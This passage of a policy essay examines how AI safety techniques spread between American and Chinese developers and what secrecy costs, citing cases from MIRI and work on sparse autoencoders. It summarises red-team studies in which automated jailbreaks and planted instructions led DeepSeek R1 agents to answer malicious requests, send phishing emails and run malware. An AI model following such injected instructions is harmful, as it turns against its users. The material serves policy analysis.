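China also had contacts with American scientists. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China started late in nuclear science, power and safety, and was eager to learn. In the 1990s, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material. These exchanges ended in 1999, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American weapon designs. According to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed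 official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026.

The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, including with helicopters and night-vision goggles, but had not supplied locks for the weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American technology might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. A rival can therefore refuse a safety device even when its owner is willing to share it.

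Some opponents of sharing feared that locks on nuclear weapons would encourage riskier behaviour. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles is fairly safe from theft and unauthorised launches, but it needs time to prepare an attack. With good locks, it might feel safe enough to keep complete weapons in the field, where they could be used within minutes in a crisis. The same risk compensation could make an AI developer bolder.

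Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so do others. Russia already had a large and advanced arsenal, so American help could not improve it much, and the Soviet collapse had made the theft of Russian weapons an urgent worry. China's arsenal was much smaller, and the United States had more to lose by improving it. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors from those of complexity and trust.

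They are also better evidence of what the United States was willing to give than of what recipients did with it. Soviet engineers eventually built their own locks, but Soviet leaders had strong reasons to keep control of their weapons and might have ordered the locks without any American help.

### Is an alignment method a simple lock?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this history to AI. It suggests that the United States may again find it in its own interest to make its competitors safer, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But technical help with safety might also advance China's AI capabilities, so RAND considers risk management procedures and incident reporting a safer choice.

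RLHF resembles the simple lock because engineers can learn it from a published paper. A competent team still has to work out many details, but it can do so without the inventors' help. Unlike the lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, RLHF also makes a model more useful.

Other methods are closer to the complex lock. Suppose an American laboratory offers to fit a deception detector to a Chinese company's private model. The engineers would need access to the model to collect the activations that train the detector, and they would learn about the model's architecture and perhaps its weaknesses. The Chinese company would learn how the Americans choose their examples and judge whether a detector is reliable. Both sides might refuse for the reasons Ding gives.

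This problem is smaller for models whose weights are public, which include many leading Chinese models. American researchers can download one, build a detector for it and publish the result without asking permission, whereas no government could have tested a lock on another country's warhead this way. The model's developer can then decide whether to use the detector.

Rivals are also likely to adopt a technique faster if it protects them than if it mostly protects others. A nuclear lock gives a government more control over its own weapons, so almost any government will want one. A method that stops an AI system from disobeying its developer is attractive for the same reason. A safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse to help a customer build a weapon mostly protects other people, and the developer may lose some customers by using it.

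### What Chinese developers took from published research

Chinese companies adopted RLHF quickly. Alibaba described using it to train its Qwen chat models in September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

DeepSeek borrowed constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic developed to make models harmless and published in 2022. Developers write a list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using those principles, then judges which of two answers follows them better. These judgements replace many of the human ratings that RLHF would need.

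The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites this approach by name. DeepSeek used it for questions whose answers a program can't check, and had the model vote on the quality of its own answers. The company reported that this considerably improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations, in which people or other models rate its answers. DeepSeek therefore used a safety technique at least partly to improve its product.

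DeepSeek also trained its reasoning model R1 for safety. It collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and trained a separate reward model on the labels. It published this in *Nature* in September 2025, along with a description of the filter that protects its online service. The filter flags conversations that contain suspicious keywords, and another model then reviews them.

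Chinese institutions have also adopted the idea of a frontier risk framework, in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing company that works on AI safety, published one in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a system must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The dangers it covers, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, are similar to those in the frameworks OpenAI and Anthropic had published earlier.

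The companies with China's leading commercial models don't have to follow this framework. Some have made weaker promises, none of them legally binding. Zhipu AI joined an international set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar domestic commitments that December.

Interpretability has spread mainly through universities and research institutes. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders for a small model from Meta. They used and improved methods that researchers at American companies had published, and released the results for anyone to use.

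Personal contact may also have helped. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. But most American safety research has no foreign co-authors, so publication probably spreads more of it than collaboration does.

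### Ideas that travelled the other way

Chinese researchers have also improved on the methods they adopted. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a team at Peking University dealt with a weakness of ordinary RLHF, which asks raters to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one judgement. A refusal may be harmless but useless, and raters may disagree about which matters more. The team collected the two judgements separately and trained two models, a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. They then trained the language model to

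maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over many prompts and answers, and d is the amount of harm that the developer will tolerate. In practice, the algorithm maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d). It raises λ while average harm is above the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. The developer can therefore set a limit on harm without guessing beforehand how much helpfulness to give up for it.

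The team released its data, and researchers in other countries have used it in their own safety work. Everyone gained from the improvement, which is what supporters of sharing hope for.

A more influential Chinese method came from research on mathematics. DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. The standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models trains an additional network to estimate how well the model is likely to do. GRPO does without it by having the model write several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards:

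A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one of four answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes answers like the correct one more likely. This method, GRPO, saves memory and computation. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, soon used it in a new version of its Tülu model.

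Bucknall and colleagues mention an older example, residual networks, which a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced in 2015. They made it much easier to train networks with many layers, and the Transformer architecture behind today's language models uses the same idea. An American company paid for the research, so it isn't a clear case of one rival giving a technique to another.

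Neither GRPO nor residual networks came from safety research. They spread because they saved developers time and money, and developers could learn about them without diplomacy or joint laboratories.

### Testing the safeguards

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested how easily they could get DeepSeek's R1 to answer harmful requests. They chose 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection that covers subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used an automated method to find wordings that would get past the safeguards. They compared R1 with five American models:

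| Model | Developer | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. R1 and Llama differed on only two of 50 requests, which could easily be chance. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance. But the gap between the two OpenAI models is almost as large, so the developer's country explains only part of the variation.

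The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published a larger study at the end of September 2025. It downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own machines. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while working for a user. Agents running on R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. In these simulations, some agents sent phishing emails or ran malicious software.

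The US government wants other countries to use American AI, and the Commerce Secretary presented CAISI's study as a warning against relying on foreign models. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, although Cisco's team had already found R1 easy to jailbreak. CAISI also ran a downloaded copy of the model, without the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. According to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, R1 alone is about as safe as GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the filter. CAISI's method shows what a criminal could do with a private copy, but it probably overstates how often DeepSeek's own customers would get harmful answers.

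*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) examined a newer model, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released without a safety evaluation. The model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that could help with weapons as well as legitimate research, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. This is more worrying than R1's result because the model was more capable and anyone could download it.

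In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested Chinese and American models against its risk framework in seven areas, including deception, self-replication and cyberattacks. None of the models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory develops its own models, so it isn't a disinterested judge either, but it published unfavorable results about models from both countries.

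### Who pays for a safeguard

One hypothesis is that rivals adopt safety techniques that improve their products and neglect those that only reduce performance. Much of the evidence fits. RLHF and constitutional AI made chatbots better, and Chinese companies adopted them soon after publication. Resistance to jailbreaks attracts few customers, and DeepSeek's R1 had little of it even though methods for improving it were public.

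DeepSeek's 106,000 safety examples and its filter cost money and sometimes make the service less helpful. A company may still want them because a chatbot that gives out bomb recipes can ruin the company's reputation, or because the law requires some safeguards.

Meta's Llama also suggests that the pattern isn't specific to rivals, since it was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1 and its developer was American. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, graded eight companies' safety practices in late 2025. It gave grades in the D range to three Chinese companies, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, though American companies also earned the best grades.

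According to Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, Ding was puzzled that China had achieved what he called "a remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. That record is evidence against the idea that China neglects safety in general. In both industries, an accident obviously harms the organisation responsible, and strict regulators check its work. An AI company bears a much smaller share of the harm if a stranger downloads its model and uses it to make a weapon.

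A developer can lose money by using a safety technique even if it gets the technique for free. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year in computation and lost customers, and prevents accidents that would cost the world an average of $50 million a year. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, the safeguard saves it $5 million a year, half of what it spends. A foreign laboratory that gives away the technique spares the developer the cost of inventing it, but the developer still loses $5 million a year by using it. An expected fine of $6 million a year for going without the safeguard would make using it the less expensive choice.

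Someone who wants to make a rival's AI safer should therefore find out why the rival hasn't adopted a technique. If its engineers don't know how to implement it, a paper or a piece of software may be enough. If they know how but the safeguard would drive away customers, another paper about it probably won't help. A version that drives away fewer customers could help, and so could pressure from customers or regulators.

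Rivals are often most likely to adopt the safety techniques that improve their products, which are also the ones people most want to withhold. Purely protective techniques are safer to share, but rivals may not use them.

### When the safeguard is censorship

The Chinese state can make companies adopt safeguards that customers don't want. A 2024 standard from the country's cybersecurity standards committee sets out how developers should test a public chatbot before releasing it. They need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from undermining state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

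These requirements give developers a reason to get good at classifying questions and controlling answers. Some of this work could also reduce dangerous misuse, since the list includes terrorism and the promotion of violence. But a company will put most effort into the answers most likely to get it into trouble with the authorities.

The Peking University method would work equally well for censorship. A censor would only have to label criticism of the Communist Party as harmful when training the cost model.

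Chinese models reflect the state's views to some extent, even when people run them outside China. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models. The evaluation of Kimi K2.5 also found political bias and narrow censorship, especially in Chinese. Training has therefore shaped the political answers of models that readily answered dangerous questions. This fits the view that developers adopt what somebody makes them adopt, although teaching a model to give an official answer to a plain question is easier than making it withstand a determined attacker.

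Alignment training is only part of how DeepSeek controls its app's answers. The app has deleted answers about forbidden subjects after starting to display them, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the output. Users who downloaded the model avoided that filter but not the effects of training.

Even those effects were fairly easy to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Experts had identified about 300 subjects that China censors, and the company collected about 40,000 prompts on them to retrain the model. Perplexity reported that the new version reasoned about as well as the original. Alignment methods therefore give a government much firmer control over a service it regulates than over a model that people can download and change.

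Giving China a method that makes refusals harder to break would prevent crimes, but it would also make it harder for people to use jailbreaks to get around censorship. A partial solution would be to share methods that depend on dangerous scientific content, such as a classifier for questions about pathogens. Censors could still copy the design, but they would have to supply their own forbidden subjects and examples.

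Withholding older methods would achieve little. Chinese companies already use RLHF, and Peking University has published a version that suits censorship at least as well as the original.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

Governments could change what developers have to adopt, so talks between the United States and China might matter more than another technical paper. Until recently, these talks were limited. Bucknall and colleagues describe an official meeting about AI held in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

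The two governments went further in September 2026, when Donald Trump hosted Xi in Washington. Before the summit, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a proposed system for each country to warn the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. After the summit, the two governments announced such a channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

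Neither announcement promised to share alignment techniques. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought an arrangement for reporting incidents was possible, but they did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share America's lead. One likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

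Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to warn each other about. The channel could therefore improve safety practices in both countries even if neither shared a technique. It is also close to what RAND considered the safer form of cooperation.

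The dialogue may still cover some technical subjects. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent's account of their main agreement on AI, that no major military operation should begin unless a person is involved. That is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, so other countries can't tell exactly what the two leaders promised. Rediff's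 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state media report that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against "globalist regulation" of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that on the day of the meeting, the two sides still had to settle how the incident channel would work. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Iran. None of these accounts describes a separate session of the AI dialogue or an exchange of testing methods.

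The United States tightened its restrictions on chips in the same week. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that new rules would limit Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that keeping America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His government was trying to slow China's AI development while preparing to discuss how to test the resulting models. The two policies are compatible, but Chinese officials may be reluctant to explain their models' weaknesses to a government that wants those models to fall behind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

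## Whether safety techniques can be kept secret, and what secrecy costs

Safety techniques are harder to contain than AI chips, which the United States can restrict because somebody has to make and ship them. A technique can cross a border in an email or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs, so anyone who wants to withhold one needs to know how long it will stay secret.

Whether a technique can be kept secret depends partly on what a rival has to learn. If it is an idea that fits in a sentence, such as rewarding a language model for answers that a program can check, one careless remark can give it away. If it is the know-how that makes the idea work, such as which settings keep a large training run stable, a rival usually has to hire people who have it or work through months of failed attempts.

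### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the details of the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. A little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper on how it had trained the model.

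OpenAI's announcement had already revealed that the approach worked, so DeepSeek could commit engineers and chips to it with much less fear that it would fail.

OpenAI stayed ahead for four months after going public with the technique, but it had the technique to itself for longer than that. Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023 and later linked it to the company's work on reasoning. R1 came out about 14 months after that first report. A laboratory can protect a technique for longer by never selling a product that uses it, but few companies can afford to do that.

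R1's test scores also made it look closer to the leading models than it was in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write, surely with some exaggeration, that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think two open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, the engineering that made reasoning models worth paying for took much longer to spread than the idea behind them, which spread within months.

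### How far open models lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models with public weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not clearly better than that day's best open model. It used this label if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test data. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

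The lag also varies by subject, as two later estimates listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page show:

| What Epoch measured | When | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

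The true gap in general capability may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests use simple setups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

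These figures compare models, so they are only a rough guide to how long a technique stays secret. A rival may understand a technique but lack the chips to build an equally good model, in which case the technique spread faster than the model scores suggest. A rival may also match a model without learning the technique, for example by training on that model's answers. Many of the methods in open models were never secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba learned RLHF from published papers, so a lag of four months partly reflects how long engineers take to apply published methods.

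The best open models were a reasonable stand-in for what Chinese companies had put on the market in spring 2026, even though OpenAI has also released open models and some Chinese models are closed. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released on the same day that April.

How far a rival lags in models may be no guide to how soon it will adopt safety techniques. A developer can neglect a safeguard even when the method is public, as R1's weak resistance to jailbreaks showed.

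### Leaks and rediscovery

People carry techniques between companies. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A new employee can't lawfully bring a former employer's trade secrets, but will remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone can save a team months.

Techniques can also get out through theft. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Discussions like OpenAI's mostly reveal ideas, while hundreds of engineering files can also contain a good deal of know-how.

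Better security helps less than one might expect if rivals can also find the technique themselves. Suppose a rival would take 12 months on average to rediscover a method, 24 months to get it from a leak and 24 months to work it out from a released product. If each of these is equally likely to happen at any moment and they are independent, their rates add up:

1/12 + 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/6

The secret then lasts six months on average. Perfect security would prevent every leak, leaving a rate of 1/12 + 1/24, or 1/8, per month, so the secret would last eight months on average, two months longer. The gain would be far larger for a method that nobody else was likely to discover, such as one that needed ten years of unfashionable theory.

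### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

MIRI, Soares's organisation, believed it was doing research of that kind. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. This policy is the nearest thing to a trial of secrecy in alignment research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly.

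MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct from the start, instead of training neural networks and examining them afterwards. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares, then its executive director, explained why MIRI could not tell whether its results would be safe to share. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This shows how large rounding errors could be but never makes a calculation faster, so publishing a result like that would not speed up AI. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it could take years to learn which kind of result MIRI had.

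Soares also thought secrecy would make research faster. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. Secrecy would also save them time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders, who he thought got little from them. He compared the work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose discoveries about electricity and magnetism became far more useful once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

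The reports from the retreats count as evidence, but they come from an organisation that encouraged its staff to worry about dangerous ideas. Researchers without that worry would have had less to gain from meeting in private.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI, making it harder to recruit and judge people, get outside criticism, help other researchers and raise money. He still predicted "a significant net speed-up" in research, and wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new work to fail soon.

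Two years later MIRI stopped treating the project as its main effort. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that it had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he didn't mention secrecy. Lack of money was not the problem, since MIRI received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy alone and felt no need for a formal fundraiser.

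In 2018, Soares justified MIRI's secrecy partly by arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to outreach. According to its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI now gives policy and public communication priority over research, because it doubts that alignment research can succeed in time.

### What participants said

Secrecy at MIRI also applied between colleagues. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that managers told staff not to ask one another what they were working on. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Others who knew the organisation have disputed parts of her account, and she left before the 2018 announcement, so her account doesn't cover how the later policy worked.

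Dividing researchers into groups that keep secrets from each other makes a leak less likely but reduces the number of useful conversations. Suppose 20 researchers all know a secret, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it. The chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they split into five groups of four and each secret stays within one group, the chance for any one secret falls to 19%. But 20 people form 190 pairs who could discuss a problem, and five groups of four form only 30. This is a bad trade for researchers who still don't know which problem to solve, though it may be a good one for an army with a finished design.

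*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes a later project, in which a small team worked with Soares from September 2022. Soares spent about one week in six with them, roughly four hours a day. Kwa says Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because he thought the ideas were close to insights that could advance capabilities. The team could share its own ideas with outsiders but needed his approval to share his. Since the project was meant to teach them how he thought, they often couldn't tell whose idea was whose. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

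He came to think the team had been too cautious. He says the team feared that its way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work. But the team itself struggled for many months to learn that way of thinking from its source, so competitors seem unlikely to have picked it up from a few conversations.

Secrecy also delayed criticism. When the team eventually discussed its work with another researcher, the other researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. This is probably the clearest harm anyone has described from MIRI's secrecy, because the account includes what the team would have learned and what Kwa would have done differently.

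Another member, Jeremy Gillen, considered the restrictions "basically reasonable". He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. He estimated that communication problems between Soares and the team had roughly halved the team's speed. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and a shortage of concrete problems. Publication would not have fixed either of these by itself.

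Kwa would rather have kept the team's work public until it began to produce impressive results, and then made it private, since a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. This would have brought criticism early, when the team most needed it. But a rival could then have used the published work to reach all but the last step.

### Why MIRI's failure proves little

A project this ambitious would probably have failed anyway. Suppose research of this kind succeeds 5% of the time when researchers publish and 3% of the time when they don't. Secrecy would then remove two fifths of the chance of success. But the project would fail 95% of the time in the open and 97% of the time in secret, so a single failure is very weak evidence that secrecy does harm. Someone who thought it equally likely that secrecy has this effect or none should raise their probability that it has this effect from 50% to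 about 50.5% after hearing of the failure.

MIRI published some theoretical work during the same years, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents and another for reasoning when all the hypotheses under consideration may be wrong. Comparing this work with the secret projects wouldn't settle the question, because MIRI chose what to release and warned that its public work wasn't representative of the rest.

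The participants' accounts are more informative than the outcome because they describe how secrecy affected particular decisions. They show that secrecy can keep a team on a poor project longer, but not how often this happens or whether MIRI's secrecy ever kept a dangerous idea from someone who would have used it.

Secrecy also reduced what other people could learn from the failure. MIRI's announcement described the goal of the abandoned project but not the technical approaches it had tried, so another group with the same goal could spend years repeating them.

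### What outsiders learned about sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in a model, shows how a published negative result can inform research priorities. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in user requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler and need much less compute. The team published the result as an informal post because it didn't think the work suited a paper, and it gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

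Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders under a wider range of difficult conditions and found no consistent advantage over simple methods. The autoencoders at first looked promising for other jobs, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simpler methods could do those jobs about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. Two of them had also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two tests weren't fully independent.

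A further test helps explain why the method had looked better than it was. Researchers had often judged autoencoders by how well they reconstructed a model's activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. An autoencoder can therefore appear to work well when judged by reconstruction, even if it misses most of the features.

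Without these results, a company might have relied on a sparse autoencoder to catch dangerous requests when a probe that needs little compute would have caught more of them. Publication also saves effort. If it takes five people six months to discover that a method works less well than hoped, ten teams working in secret will spend a total of 25 person-years on it. If the first team publishes promptly, the other nine can avoid most of that work.

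DeepMind would have learned of its own failure even if it had published nothing, so openness mainly benefited everyone else. Openness didn't guarantee a quick correction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that surprisingly few negative results came before it, and that many of the positive ones examined a single example and did not always compare it rigorously with simpler methods. Researchers get more credit for success than for failure. But once somebody ran the comparison, others could repeat it with different models and data, which nobody outside MIRI could do with MIRI's work.

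### When withholding brings a result under export control

American law favours publication. President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American university research. It covers "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but not proprietary research or industrial development. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if national security requires control.

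The main export regulations follow the same principle. They generally don't apply to published information, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers can lose this exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

Sharing a training method privately can carry more legal risk than publishing it. A laboratory that posts a paper online usually needs no export licence, even though engineers in any country can read it. If the laboratory decides the method is too dangerous to publish and instead sends it to a few trusted colleagues abroad, US export rules may apply. They may also apply if it explains the method to a foreign colleague in California, because the rules treat some disclosures to foreign citizens within the United States as exports.

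A laboratory needs a licence to share a withheld method only if the regulations list the technology or restrict the recipient, the destination or the intended use. But a small research group may not know whether any of these conditions applies, and may be unable to afford a lawyer to find out. It might then publish everything or share nothing, when sharing the method with a few expert reviewers would have been better.

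The Commerce Department applied the same distinction to AI models in January 2025, in a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights were public. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced or commissioned it. They therefore mostly can't classify an alignment method that a company develops with its own money, unless the company takes a government contract or works with information that is already classified. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act can restrict even when a private person works it out alone.

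### What companies keep to themselves, and why

Leading companies rarely have to consider classification because they already keep much of their work secret for their own reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. Nearly all the details would have helped a competitor, and some might also have helped a reckless developer.

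OpenAI also gave mixed reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation, which could become harder if it trained the model to make the reasoning fit for users to read. It also mentioned competitive advantage. Its competitor DeepSeek then let users read R1's reasoning in full. Within weeks, OpenAI began showing users of a newer model more detailed summaries of its reasoning, although the safety argument had not changed.

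The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Only weeks earlier, though, the company had published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. A negative result about a safety tool gives competitors little they can sell, so the company loses little by publishing it. A six-month delay is longer than the average lag that Epoch found between open and closed models, so some competitors may have reached the same result independently by the time a delayed paper appears.

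Companies share some sensitive information privately. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, all American at the time, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This works well for a newly discovered jailbreak, which several companies may need to fix before criminals learn of it. But the arrangement leaves out Chinese developers, whose models may have the same weakness, and most academics, who might find a better fix.

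Whom a company refuses can help show whether it keeps a method secret for safety or for profit. A company that withholds a method only because criminals could misuse it should be willing to share it with a careful competitor and with outside researchers who agree to protect it. Anthropic's promise to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with other developers fits a safety motive. A company that lets its own product team use a method but won't show it to another company's safety team is probably protecting its profits.
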